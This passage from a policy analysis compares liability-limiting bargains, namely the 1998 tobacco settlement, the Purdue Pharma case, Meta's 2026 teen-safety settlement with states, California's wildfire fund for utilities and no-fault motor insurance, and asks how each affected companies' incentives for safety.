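The states gave up all claims over the companies' past conduct. They also gave up future claims for money based on people's use of cigarettes that the companies made and sold in the ordinary way. For example, a state cannot sue again for the cost of treating someone who started smoking in 2010. The states can still go to court to enforce the agreement.

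Smokers could still sue for their own injuries. In 2000 a Florida jury awarded $145 billion to a class of sick smokers, a verdict that the 1997 proposal would have prevented. The state's supreme court threw out the award in 2006 and ended the class action, but it let smokers rely on many of the jury's findings in individual suits, which thousands filed. The federal government had also kept its right to sue. It did so in 1999, and in 2006 a judge found that the companies had defrauded the public for decades, though the government won no damages.

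### Damages that work like a tax

Ordinary damages depend on the harm that a company has already done. The yearly payments under the 1998 agreement depend mostly on how many cigarettes the companies sell now. Before inflation, the formula for the four original companies when sales are below their 1997 level is

payment = B × (0.02 + 0.98 × V/V₀)

B is the scheduled payment, which reached $9 billion in 2018. V is the number of cigarettes the companies sell in a year, and V₀ is the number they sold in 1997, about 476 billion. If sales fall by half, the payment falls to 51% of B, or $4.59 billion. The companies divide the total by current market share, so each pack sold adds about 37 cents to its maker's bill, before inflation, as an excise tax would.

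Every company that signed owed about the same amount on each pack, so they could all raise prices without losing customers to one another. A fixed yearly sum would not have raised prices, and the companies' shareholders would have paid it.

In *The Tobacco Deal* (1998), the economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer show that such payments cost the industry little. They estimate that the taxes in the 1997 proposal would have raised about $13 billion a year for governments, of which the companies would have borne about $1 billion and smokers the rest.

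An example with round numbers shows why. Suppose the companies sell 24 billion packs a year at a profit of 30 cents each. A charge of 40 cents a pack, passed on in full to smokers, cuts sales by only 8% because many smokers are addicted. Governments collect about $8.8 billion on the remaining 22 billion packs. The companies lose only their profit on the packs they no longer sell, about $580 million.

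Prices changed much as this predicts. In November 1998, as the states signed, the major companies raised the wholesale price by 45 cents a pack, about 21% of the retail price according to Levy and Meara (2006) in *The Effect of the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement on Prenatal Smoking*.

In *Smoke-Filled Rooms* (2002), Viscusi objects that lawyers and attorneys general in effect taxed smokers without a vote in any legislature. He also disputes that the states had lost money on smoking. Smokers need more medical care, but they die younger and so draw less in pensions and nursing care, and they already paid cigarette taxes. His accounting weakens the states' claim to be recovering a loss, but it counts early deaths as savings, so it does not show that cigarettes were harmless.

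### Cigarette makers outside the agreement

A company that had not signed would owe nothing, so it could undercut the prices of the companies that had signed by the full amount of the payment. The agreement addressed this in two ways.

Small companies that joined the 1998 settlement within about three months owed nothing on sales up to their market share that year, or 125% of their 1997 share if that was higher. They paid on any sales above that level, so they had little reason to expand by cutting prices.

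The agreement pressed the states to act against companies that had not signed it. If the signatories lost more than two percentage points of market share because of the agreement, their payments would fall by 3% for each further point, so a loss of ten points would cut payments by 24%. A state could avoid the cut by passing a model law aimed at the companies that had not signed and enforcing it diligently. Its share of the cut then passed to states that had not done so. A state that failed to act could therefore lose its whole payment for the year, and all 46 states passed the law.

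The model law requires a company outside the agreement to put money into an escrow account for every cigarette it sells, about 38 cents a pack since 2007, before adjusting for inflation. The company gets the money back after 25 years unless a state has won a judgment against it. The stated purpose is sound, because smokers fall ill decades after they start, and a small company could take its profits and disappear before anyone sued (the judgment-proof problem). But the law also raised outside companies' costs to about the level of the signatories', even for companies that had never deceived anyone.

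The settlement only partly protected the signatories from competition. By 2003, companies outside the settlement had about 8% of the market, and the signatories demanded a cut of more than $1 billion in that year's payment. The argument over which states had enforced the law lasted years. Bulow and Klemperer warned that the settlements set a dangerous precedent for collusion, because companies in any industry could settle a lawsuit by agreeing with the government on a charge that customers pay and competitors cannot avoid.

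### How states came to depend on cigarette sales

The companies must pay for as long as they sell cigarettes in the United States. A state that persuades people to stop smoking therefore loses settlement money and cigarette tax revenue, though its residents become healthier.

Many states made themselves more dependent on the payments by selling bonds that they promised to repay from future settlement money. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2014 that about $36 billion of these bonds were outstanding. Nine states and several other governments had raised about $3 billion from one especially risky type and promised to repay $64 billion. If smoking fell faster than the bonds' designers had assumed, the settlement payments would not be enough to repay the bonds.

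The states' interest in the companies' survival soon affected a case brought by smokers. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading people about "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond, which it said might bankrupt it and make it miss its next payment to the states. More than thirty attorneys general, whose offices had sued the industry a few years before, asked the court to reduce the bond, and the judge did. The Illinois Supreme Court later overturned the award.

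The bond dispute is the clearest evidence that a shared revenue stream can weaken pressure on a company even when the settlement does not block private lawsuits. Many states still fought smoking in the same years by raising cigarette taxes and banning smoking in restaurants and bars, and a higher cigarette tax can bring in more money even as sales fall.

### How little went to preventing smoking

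The agreement did not require states to spend the money on health. GAO reported in 2007 that between 2000 and 2005 states put about 30% of it into health care, 23% into covering budget shortfalls and 3.5% into tobacco control.

Little had changed two decades later. In its annual report *Broken Promises to Our Children*, the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids expected states to collect $25.9 billion from the settlements and tobacco taxes in the 2024 budget year. It expected them to spend $728.6 million, equal to 2.8% of that total, on preventing tobacco use and helping people quit. The CDC recommends spending about $3.3 billion. The $728.6 million would be a larger percentage of the settlement money alone, because most of the $25.9 billion comes from taxes.

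The agreement did pay directly for one prevention programme. It established what is now the Truth Initiative, which runs advertising campaigns to discourage teenagers from smoking.

### Fewer cigarettes, but no safer ones

Americans smoked less than half as many cigarettes in 2019 as in 1998, according to NAAG. Regular smoking among high school students fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 6.0% in 2019.

The agreement accounts for only part of the decline in teenage smoking. Teenage smoking was at or near its peak in 1997, so some decline was likely anyway. It fell quickly until about 2003 and then hardly changed for several years, although the agreement was still in force. States also raised cigarette taxes, cities restricted indoor smoking, and Congress more than doubled the federal tax in 2009. Later, many teenagers turned to e-cigarettes, which 27.5% of high school students were using in 2019.

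The price increase of 1998 is easier to study because it was sudden and nationwide. Levy and Meara used records of 10 million births to see whether pregnant women smoked less after it. Earlier research implied that smoking during pregnancy would fall by between 7% and 21%. After allowing for the existing downward trend, Levy and Meara found a much smaller drop. Pregnant women may differ from other smokers, but the result is a reason to be cautious about estimates that assume a strong response to price.

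In *The Economic Impacts of the Tobacco Settlement* (2002), Cutler, Gruber and colleagues projected that the longer lives resulting from the settlement would be worth $65 billion to Massachusetts residents alone by 2025, about ten times as much as any other effect, including the payments to the state. They note that the net benefit depends on how much weight one gives to the pleasure people lose by smoking less. Even a quarter of the projected health gain would exceed the money the state received.

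All of these gains come from people smoking less, which is a change in activity. The agreement gave companies almost no reason to take more care over the product. If a cigarette caused half as many cancers, its maker would still pay the same 37 cents a pack. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Suits Could Reshape Industry, Not Just Profits* (2026) observes that a cigarette today is nearly identical to one from 1995. The payments did accidentally favour one kind of safer product, because they do not apply to e-cigarettes. These expose adult smokers who switch to fewer toxic chemicals, but they have also drawn in teenagers who might never have smoked.

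Regulators made changes to cigarettes that the settlement had not. To prevent house fires, New York began in 2004 to require cigarettes that tend to go out when nobody is drawing on them, and every other state followed. In 1997 the industry had offered to accept FDA authority over tobacco in exchange for immunity. Congress gave the FDA that authority in 2009 without granting the industry immunity.

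The advertising rules had mixed results. The agreement banned cartoons such as Joe Camel, billboards, branded merchandise and payments for showing cigarettes in films, but it did not limit how much the companies could spend. According to the Federal Trade Commission, their spending on advertising and promotion rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003. Most of the 2003 total paid for discounts, which partly undid the price increase. Companies also continued to advertise in magazines with many young readers until California sued R.J. Reynolds under the agreement. In 2002 a judge found that the company had targeted teenagers and fined it $20 million, though the fine was later reduced.

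### The Purdue case and people who did not consent

The cigarette companies needed Congress because a release binds only those who agree to it. The Sackler family tried to get around this limit in bankruptcy court. The family owned Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller that thousands of plaintiffs blamed for a national addiction crisis. The Sacklers took about $11 billion out of the company in the years before it filed for bankruptcy in 2019. They later offered to return up to $6 billion in exchange for a court order ending opioid lawsuits against the family, including those of victims who had never agreed to the deal.

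In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to approve a bankruptcy plan that would have protected the Sacklers from lawsuits. People who go bankrupt can normally escape their debts only by giving up nearly everything they own, but the Sacklers had not filed for bankruptcy and would have kept billions. The majority also pointed out that Congress had expressly allowed this kind of release in asbestos cases, which suggested that courts had no general power to grant one.

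The four dissenters feared that without a complete release victims would end up with less, because the family might refuse to pay and the first people to sue successfully might take whatever they could recover. Over 95% of the creditors who voted had supported the plan, though most eligible creditors had not voted.

The Sacklers offered more under the new plan, which was worth $7.4 billion. They would pay up to about $6.5 billion of that over 15 years. The attorneys general of all 50 states agreed to the plan in June 2025, according to a Reuters report by Stempel, and a bankruptcy judge approved it that November. People who refuse to release the family can still sue. The Sacklers were willing to pay a little more for this narrower protection, probably because the states and most other creditors, who held the largest claims, had agreed to it. A release that binds only those who consent might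 be worth much less to a company with many small claimants and no dominant one.

### What Meta agreed to

In 2023 a group of states sued Meta over harm to teenagers. Four of them (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey) went to trial in August 2026, seeking about $200 billion in penalties. Meta settled in the second week. The judge approved the agreement the same day, 26 August, according to *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026), from the legal news service Mealey's.

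Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years and another $5 billion if other large platforms adopt similar protections, for a total of up to $17.1 billion, as the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* reports. Some accounts give a total of $18 billion, apparently because they include a separate settlement of more than $1 billion with Texas, described in ABC13 Houston's *Meta to pay Texas $1 billion in child safety case* (2026).

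The company must also change how Facebook and Instagram work for users under 18. The main requirements come from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026):

- A limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. If other platforms accept similar terms, these tighten to one hour and to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.
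- No notifications at night or during school hours unless someone changes the default.
- No counts of likes and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- The option of a feed that Meta does not personalise.
- Better methods of detecting users under 18 and removing those under 13.
- A reply within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content.

An independent auditor will have broad access to Meta's information, report regularly and be able to take concerns to the attorneys general.

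### Which claims ended and which continued

Meta's settlement ended three kinds of claim by the participating states, as *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms* (Calvert, 2026) explains. The states had accused Meta of deceiving people about the risks of its platforms, using features that encourage compulsive use by minors, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The settlement did not end claims by anyone else or claims against other companies, including the suits that states have since brought against AI developers.

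| Who is suing | What happened to their claims against Meta |
|---|---|
| 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories | Ended by the settlement |
| Texas | Ended by a separate settlement |
| Florida | Continue, because its attorney general thought the terms too weak |
| New Mexico | Continue, after the state won in court |
| Individual users and their families | Continue, except where a plaintiff settles separately |
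| School districts | Continue, except where a district settles separately |

The remaining suits can be expensive. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded one young woman $6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Thousands of similar suits are pending. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won that amount, the total would be $12 billion, about the same as Meta's guaranteed payment to the states. Many will lose or accept far less, but the risk has already prompted settlements. The first school district due for trial settled with all the companies. In October Meta settled with two teenagers, one shortly before jury selection and the other during it.

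New Mexico's case gives some idea of what the other states gave up by settling. In March a jury imposed a penalty of $375 million, and in August a judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million more, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). The total is $942 million, while California, with about 18 times as many people, will receive between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion from the settlement. The judge also limited teenagers to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, which is looser than the settlement's limit. Meta disputes the verdict, so New Mexico may have to wait for its money and could lose it.

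In October another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay an additional $25 billion penalty in a case about privacy and hate speech, which Meta says it will appeal. The other states settled different claims, so the size of that penalty doesn't prove that they settled for too little.

### How the settlement affects Meta's incentives

The guaranteed payments average $1.21 billion a year, about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Unlike the cigarette payments, they do not change with how much people use the product, nor do they depend on how many teenagers are harmed. Bloomberg Law points out that most social media companies have no price to raise, because their platforms are free. The payments therefore discourage neither use nor carelessness, though one advantage is that states won't earn more when children use the platforms more.

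Unlike the payment, the design rules directly reduce activity on the platform by limiting time. They also make each hour there somewhat safer by removing surgery filters and like counts, if the states are right about what causes harm. The 1998 agreement changed how companies advertised cigarettes but did not change the cigarettes themselves.

The conditional $5 billion is a new way to deal with competitors outside a settlement. According to *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026), Meta will pay it only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour limit, a night-time block and age checks, and together pay another $5 billion. Calvert reports that each company would have to pay that much. On either account, the states would gain at least $10 billion if both companies join, which gives them a strong reason to sue if the companies refuse. Meta would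 owe more, but it would no longer risk losing teenagers to apps with fewer restrictions. The tobacco agreement charged outsiders through state laws, whereas YouTube and TikTok can refuse to join and defend themselves in court.

Critics doubt that the rules will be strict enough. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, told Ortutay and colleagues that the agreement lets Meta define what counts as harm. An auditor using that definition could report success while children continue to see harmful material, and even two hours of it is still harmful. Béjar had testified that Meta surveyed how often users encountered bullying and self-harm but published more flattering figures about violations of its own policies.

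Others object to making rules through settlements at all. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Bond (2026), in *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'*, that legislatures and agencies normally regulate an industry, under procedures that protect constitutional rights. Age checks may also require companies to collect more data about everyone. But avoiding constitutional objections is part of what a state gets in exchange for a release. NAAG lists this as a strength of the tobacco agreement, because companies cannot raise constitutional defences against terms they have accepted.

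The trials also made thousands of internal documents public. Isabel Sunderland of the reform group Issue One told Bond that these documents will help lawmakers write better rules. Tobacco litigation in the 1990s similarly released millions of pages of company files. A fund that replaced lawsuits before anyone had sued would produce no such record unless its terms required disclosure.

Meta's obligations expire after ten years, but the restrictions on cigarette advertising have no end date.

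## California's wildfire fund for electric utilities since 2019

When a power line burns down a house in California, the owner can still sue the utility for the full loss. In 2019 the state limited how much of that loss the utility's shareholders must ultimately bear. Shareholders get the full protection only if the utility has a yearly safety certificate, so this bargain is the closest of the five to the safe harbours proposed for AI developers.

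### Why the utilities faced ruin

California's constitution requires the government to compensate people when it takes or damages their property for public use. A claim for this compensation is called inverse condemnation. State courts also apply this requirement to private electric utilities, which serve the public and can take land for their lines. It makes utilities strictly liable for property their equipment burns, as PG&E, the largest of them, tells its customers.

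The courts reasoned that a utility could spread the cost among everyone who uses electricity. But a utility can raise its rates only if the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) agrees. San Diego Gas & Electric asked to charge customers $379 million for fires in 2007. The CPUC's *Proposed Decision Denying Application* (2017) rejected the request because the company had not managed its equipment reasonably, and the commissioners adopted that decision in November 2017. Utilities were thus strictly liable to fire victims but could recover the money from customers only by proving they had been prudent.

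Fires had already burned thousands of homes north of San Francisco when, in November 2018, a worn hook on an old PG&E transmission line broke and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E estimated its possible liabilities at more than $30 billion and filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. It eventually agreed to pay $25.5 billion, including $13.5 billion for individual victims, half of that in PG&E shares. Credit agencies also downgraded the other two large utilities, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric, because a single bad fire could bankrupt them too.

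### What the utilities received and what they paid

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1054 on 12 July 2019. It created a fund that could pay about $21 billion in claims, funded half by the shareholders of the three utilities and half by the utilities' customers. By June 2026 the utilities had paid in $9.6 billion and customers $5.1 billion, according to the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), the public body that oversees the fund. The customer charge adds about $3 a month to a PG&E bill and runs until the end of 2035.

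The law bars the utilities from recovering their own contributions from customers (Counsel Stack, *§ 3292*). It also set their shares in advance, at 64.2% for PG&E, 31.5% for Edison and 4.3% for San Diego Gas & Electric. The shares roughly reflect how much dangerous territory each company serves, so the contribution is a flat levy that doesn't fall when a company prevents more fires.

A claim goes through several steps:

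1. Victims and their insurers sue the utility or settle with it, as they did before 2019.
2. The utility, its insurance or its customers cover the first $1 billion of claims from fires in any one year.
3. The fund reimburses the utility for anything above that. The fund's administrator checks only that each settlement shows "reasonable business judgment".
4. Once the utility has paid nearly all the claims, the CPUC reviews whether its conduct was prudent.
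5. A prudent utility owes the fund nothing. An imprudent one must repay what the CPUC disallows within six months, up to a cap.

At the fourth step, the CPUC presumes that the utility acted reasonably if it held a valid safety certificate when the fire started. The utility has to prove that it was prudent only if opponents first raise a "serious doubt" about its conduct, according to the law firm Nossaman's *Landmark Legislation Creates New Wildfire Fund*. Before 2019, the utility had to prove its prudence from the start.

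The cap is 20% of the shareholders' equity in the utility's transmission and distribution network. A utility loses the cap if it had no valid certificate on the day of the fire, or if the administrator finds that it showed "conscious or willful disregard of the rights and safety of others".

The Woolsey Fire shows how much a utility's shareholders could lose without these terms. Edison's equipment started the fire near Los Angeles in 2018, before the fund existed, so Edison had neither the presumption of prudence nor the cap. Under a settlement put to the CPUC in December 2025, Edison could recover only 35% of a $5.6 billion balance from customers, which would leave its shareholders with about $3.7 billion in claims and legal costs, according to Energy Central's *Preview of the California Public Utilities Commission's December 18, 2025 Voting Meeting* (2025).

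### A $10 billion fire at PG&E

Suppose PG&E's equipment had started a fire in the summer of 2025 that led to $10 billion in claims. PG&E's *Kincade and Dixie AB 1054 Wildfire Cost Review and Recovery FAQs* (2025) gives the figures for working out who would pay. Customer-funded self-insurance would cover the first $1 billion, except for 5%, or $50 million, which PG&E would bear. The CPUC does not review that first $1 billion for prudence. The fund would pay the other $9 billion. PG&E's cap, calculated from its 2025 equity, is $4.7 billion.

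| The CPUC's finding | PG&E's part of the first $1 billion | Repayment to the fund | Total cost to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prudent | $50 million | Nothing | $0.05 billion |
| Imprudent, with half of the fund's payment disallowed | $50 million | $4.5 billion | $4.55 billion |
| Imprudent, with all of it disallowed | $50 million | $4.7 billion | $4.75 billion |
| The same, but with no valid certificate or with wilful disregard | $50 million | $9 billion | $9.05 billion |

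The cap saves PG&E $4.3 billion in the third case. The finding of prudence is worth more, since it saves almost everything.

Suppose PG&E could take the $30 million precaution from the earlier model, which cuts the yearly chance of such a fire from 2% to 1%. The amount PG&E would save by taking it depends on how the CPUC would judge a decision to skip it.

If the CPUC would always discover the omission and disallow the whole amount, PG&E expects to lose $95 million a year without the precaution and $0.5 million with it. The saving is $94.5 million, nearly as much as the $100 million under full liability. If the CPUC would consider PG&E prudent either way, the saving is only $0.5 million. Because of the presumption, many cases fall between these two. PG&E has a financial reason to buy the precaution only if it expects at least a 31% chance that, after a fire, opponents could overcome the presumption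 and get the whole amount disallowed.

The arrangement therefore works much like a negligence rule. Repayments for one fire reduce the cap for other fires that start within three years of it, so a company that had repaid the full $4.7 billion for one fire would owe the fund little or nothing for another in that period.

### The first test of the presumption

The fund has paid out for two PG&E fires. The Kincade Fire burned 374 buildings in Sonoma County in October 2019, and the Dixie Fire burned 1,311 in the northern Sierra in July 2021. PG&E puts the claims at $1.325 billion for Kincade and $2.15 billion for Dixie. By June 2026 the fund had paid about $128 million for Kincade and $1.006 billion for Dixie. It pays only 40% of Kincade claims above the threshold because PG&E was still in bankruptcy when that fire began.

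PG&E held a safety certificate on both dates. In November 2025 it applied for the first prudence review under the new standard and asked to charge customers about $1.9 billion for costs the fund had not covered. The company accepts that its equipment started both fires but denies that it was careless. One fire started when a cable on a transmission tower broke underneath a solid metal clamp, where a drone inspection less than six months earlier had found no damage. The tree that fell on a line and started the Dixie Fire had looked healthy to PG&E's patrols.

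The law also lets the CPUC consider factors beyond a utility's control that made a fire worse. PG&E cites extreme wind for the Kincade fire. For the Dixie fire, it cites drought, a bridge closed for repairs and an unidentified drone that forced firefighting aircraft to land.

On 13 November 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) published a proposed decision that would let PG&E recover costs from both fires (CPUC, *New Filings*, 2026). The commissioners have not yet voted on it and can change it. If they find PG&E prudent on every point, the company will owe the fund nothing.

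PG&E has still faced penalties over these fires. The CPUC fined it $125 million for Kincade, according to Power Technology. For Dixie, CBS News' *CPUC delays PG&E Dixie Fire settlement, orders changes following other fires* reports that the CPUC's enforcement staff proposed $45 million, of which PG&E would spend $40 million on digitising its own records. Together the two sums equal about 5% of the claims. A utility can break a safety rule without that violation causing the fire, so a penalty does not necessarily contradict a finding that the utility acted prudently.

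### What a utility must do to get a certificate

A state agency, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, has issued the certificates since July 2021. To get one, a utility must show that:

- it has an approved plan for preventing wildfires and is carrying it out
- it has agreed to act on the latest assessment of its safety culture
- its board has a safety committee with relevant experience
- it ties executives' pay to safety
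- its board reports to regulators on safety.

None of these conditions limits how many fires the utility may start. The agency must issue the certificate if the utility documents that it meets the conditions. An old certificate stays valid while the agency considers a request for a new one.

The large utilities have held certificates almost without interruption. PG&E had one in October 2019 while it was in bankruptcy and on criminal probation over a gas explosion. In April 2021 the CPUC placed PG&E under enhanced oversight after finding that less than 5% of its extra tree clearing in 2020 had been on its 20 most dangerous lines. The company kept its certificate, and in July 2021 a tree fell on one of its lines and started the Dixie Fire.

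Critics consider the certificate close to a formality. In March 2022 the California State Auditor found that the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety had approved seriously deficient plans, including some from utilities that had not shown they were doing the most important work first. An approved plan is the main condition for a certificate, so a utility with a deficient plan can still get one.

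One reply is that approving a flawed plan with required changes lets useful work go ahead, whereas rejecting it could cause delay. Another is that evidence of carelessness can overcome the presumption the certificate creates. Serizawa (2025), who directs the state's office for utility customers, defends the fund by arguing that no amount of prevention can eliminate the risk and that both victims and customers need protection from the cost.

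These replies justify having a fund better than they justify the certificate. The threat to refuse a certificate is also hard to carry out. Without one, a large utility would face unlimited repayment after its next fire, and that prospect could raise its borrowing costs and its customers' bills before any fire started. A regulator reluctant to cause that will tend to renew the certificate. The system would be easier to enforce if the certificate varied the cap by degrees, so that a company with a mediocre plan owed more.

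### Whether the utilities started fewer fires

The utilities have spent heavily on prevention since 2019, mostly with their customers' money. The CPUC let the three companies collect about $27 billion from customers for wildfire prevention and insurance between 2019 and 2023. Utilities normally earn a return on what they build, which gives them a reason to prefer expensive projects such as burying lines. Assembly Bill 1054 made one exception by requiring $5 billion of safety investment on which shareholders earned no profit.

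The utilities were slow at first to strengthen their power lines. According to the State Auditor, they had nearly 40,000 miles of bare line in areas of high fire danger and strengthened about 1,500 miles in 2020.

Switching off the power is quicker. In late October 2019, PG&E cut off more than 900,000 homes and businesses during a windstorm. In the terms of the earlier model, a shutoff reduces activity, and the people who lose electricity bear most of the losses. It can also prevent only fires started by the lines that the company turns off. The Kincade Fire began during a shutoff, on a transmission line that PG&E had left on.

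The clearest improvement came from a cheaper measure, adjusting equipment so that a power line switches off within a tenth of a second when something touches it. PG&E started doing this in July 2021, after the Dixie Fire began. By the company's count, lines with these settings started about two-thirds fewer fires in 2022 than the average for 2018 to 2020. Customers on those lines had more sudden outages.

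It is difficult to credit the certificate with this. PG&E had held one for almost two years before it introduced the settings, and the Dixie Fire is a more obvious reason for them. Counts of small ignitions also predict disasters poorly, because a few fires in high winds cause most of the damage. California's municipal utilities belong to neither the fund nor the certificate system, so they could in principle serve as a comparison, but most serve cities with much less forest and brush.

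### The Eaton Fire

On 7 January 2025, a fire began in Eaton Canyon, near Los Angeles, during a severe windstorm. It killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,400 buildings, many of them in Altadena. The leading theory is that an idle Edison transmission line became energised and produced sparks. Edison held a valid safety certificate at the time.

The official investigation was still open in June 2026, but the fund could pay anyway. By law, the fund covers a fire if a utility settles a claim over the fire and a court then dismisses the case, which happened in September 2025.

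The Eaton fire could use up the whole fund. Specialist firms estimate the insured losses at between $7 billion and almost $23 billion. Insurers had paid about $8 billion by March 2026, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Insured Losses from the 2025 Palisades and Eaton Wildfires* (2026). They can claim this back from Edison, and two have settled for an average of 55 cents on the dollar. If every insurer accepted that rate on losses of $15 billion, Edison would owe them about $8.3 billion. It would also have to compensate people for uninsured property, injuries and deaths. The fund held $15.1 billion in June 2026 and can borrow against future charges to customers.

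By the end of 2025, Edison had settled $1.1 billion in Eaton fire claims at a cost of only $9 million to its profits, according to Intelligent Insurer's *SoCal Edison books first $1.1bn in Eaton settlements* (2026). Its shareholders could lose more if the CPUC finds Edison imprudent, but that review comes only after the company has paid nearly all the claims. Settlements for the Kincade fire were still being completed almost seven years after it. Because a penalty would be so distant and is so uncertain, it gives today's managers less reason to be careful than its size suggests.

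Under the statute, Edison's cap on repayment also applies only until the administrator terminates the original fund for lack of money. A fire large enough to exhaust the fund might therefore remove the protection of the company that caused it, as well as other companies' protection for their earlier fires.

Victims can sue or accept an offer through a programme that Edison opened in October 2025. About 2,000 lawsuits with 30,000 plaintiffs are pending, and the first trial is due in January 2027. The council's papers give two totals for the programme's payments up to June 2026: $272 million to 1,828 claimants and $341 million to about 2,100. The average payment is about $149,000 using the first total and $162,000 using the second. By the end of July the programme had paid more than 2,400 claimants, according to Southern California Edison (2026). The fund has agreed to advance money to Edison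 each week once Edison's payments pass $1 billion, so that a shortage of cash does not delay settlements.

### Senate Bill 254 and the search for a larger fund

In September 2025, the legislature closed the original fund to new fires and created a second account for later ones. All three utilities chose to join.

| | Original fund | Account under Senate Bill 254 |
|---|---|---|
| Fires covered | 12 July 2019 to 19 September 2025 | After 19 September 2025 |
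| From customers | About $10.5 billion, until 2035 | $9 billion, from 2036 to 2045 |
| From shareholders | $7.5 billion at the start and $3 billion over ten years | $5.1 billion from 2029 to 2045, and $3.9 billion more if needed |
| Total | About $21 billion | About $18 billion |
| Assets in June 2026 | $15.1 billion | Nothing yet |

The extra $3.9 billion resembles the nuclear industry's retrospective premiums. If claims threaten to empty the account, all three companies must pay this money over five years, regardless of which one started the fire. PG&E and Edison would each owe about $373 million a year. The law also requires $6 billion of fire prevention spending on which shareholders earn no profit.

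Another change weakens the penalty for carelessness. If the CPUC finds that a utility acted imprudently in connection with a new fire, the company may subtract what it has paid into the new account from what it owes. PG&E will have paid about $2.4 billion by 2045, or $4.3 billion if the extra payments are needed. Subtracting the larger sum from its present cap of $4.7 billion would leave only $0.4 billion at risk. The cap should grow as PG&E invests in its network, so the amount at risk will probably be higher. But PG&E owes the contributions whether or not it is careful, so being able to subtract them reduces what it stands to lose from a fire.

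The legislature also ordered a study of longer-term solutions from the California Earthquake Authority, which administers the fund. The study, published in April 2026, estimated that a fund with a 75% chance of lasting 20 years would need $36 billion, twice the size of the new account. Its options included faster payments to survivors, state-run liability insurance for utilities and changes to the liability rules. Lawmakers had asked the authority to consider limits on victims' damages and on the total owed for one fire, which would have extended the utilities' protection to claims that the 2019 law did not limit. Von Kaenel (2026) reports in *Wildfire report ups pressure on California to overhaul insurance, utilities* that the study left the hardest choices about who should pay to politicians.

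Those choices remain open. Wildfire reforms failed in the legislature that summer, and in September PG&E announced that it would postpone about $2 billion of its planned 2027 investment to strengthen its finances (Vacar and Rasmus, 2026, *PGE to defer $2B in capital investments after wildfire reforms collapse*). The new account will lapse unless the administrator activates it by the end of 2028.

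## Safety effects compared, with two outside tests

The five bargains differ most in how far a company's payment depended on its own accidents.

| Bargain | Who bore the cost | Claims it removed or limited | Did the payment follow the payer's own safety record? | Other pressure for safety | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation, from 1911 | Employers, who recovered much of it through lower wages | Workers' suits against employers for carelessness | Closely for large employers, hardly at all for small ones | Suits against equipment makers; federal safety rules since 1970 | Deaths from factory machinery probably fell; deaths in coal mines rose |
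| Nuclear power, 1957 | Reactor owners and their customers, with taxpayers behind them | Claims above the cap, and claims that would otherwise fall on suppliers | Hardly; owners pay the same for each reactor | Licensing, peer inspection, the risk of losing the plant | Fewer emergency shutdowns, with no comparison group |
| Vaccines, 1986 | Buyers, through a tax on each dose | Claims over design | No | Licensing, monitoring of side effects, the risk of losing the market | Safer whooping cough and polio vaccines, with no clear link to the bargain |
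| Tobacco, 1998 | Smokers, through higher prices | States' claims, including many future ones | No; it followed sales | Smokers' own suits; federal regulation since 2009 | Less smoking, but no safer cigarettes |
| California's utilities, 2019 | Shareholders and customers | None of the victims' claims, only what shareholders must repay | Contributions do not; repayments depend on prudence, up to a cap | State regulators and fines | Fewer fires on some lines, with no clear link to the fund |

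Only workers' compensation uses experience rating, largely because workplace injuries are common enough for insurers to judge an employer by its injury record. Congress could have used experience rating for some vaccines but did not.

The companies also differ in how much they lose from an accident, apart from compensation. A meltdown destroys the owner's plant, and a dangerous side effect can end a vaccine's sales within months. A cigarette maker faces no comparable loss, because its product harms people decades later and its rivals' products do the same. A liability shield therefore removes much more of the incentive for safety in some industries than in others.

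None of the five bargains has a good comparison group. States adopted workers' compensation in different years, but the new laws raised payments and ended lawsuits at the same time. Motor insurance provides a better test because only some American states restricted lawsuits between drivers.

### No-fault motor insurance

Sixteen states adopted no-fault laws between 1971 and 1976. Under these laws, each driver's own insurer pays for medical bills and lost wages, up to a limit, no matter who caused the crash. An injured person can sue the other driver only if the injury passes a threshold, which may be a dollar amount of medical bills or a required level of severity.

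Hammitt and Rolph (1985), in *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents*, estimated that modest thresholds for suing halved the number of people who sued successfully, and that the strictest may have excluded nine-tenths of potential claimants.

In 1982 the economist Elisabeth Landes published an early estimate of the effect on deaths, which the Cato Institute's *The Faults of No-Fault* summarises. Landes compared fatal accident rates in all fifty states from 1967 to 1976, allowing for factors such as drivers' ages and petrol prices. A threshold of $500 in medical bills was associated with about 4% more fatal accidents, and a threshold of $1,500 with more than 10%. The weakest laws had no clear effect. Altogether, Landes attributed 376 to 1,009 extra fatal accidents to the new laws.

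Her explanation is that people cannot insure against some losses. If insurance covered every loss, compulsory insurance could replace liability without making drivers less careful. But victims could recover money for pain and suffering only by suing, so a no-fault law freed careless drivers from paying for it and imposed no other charge in its place.

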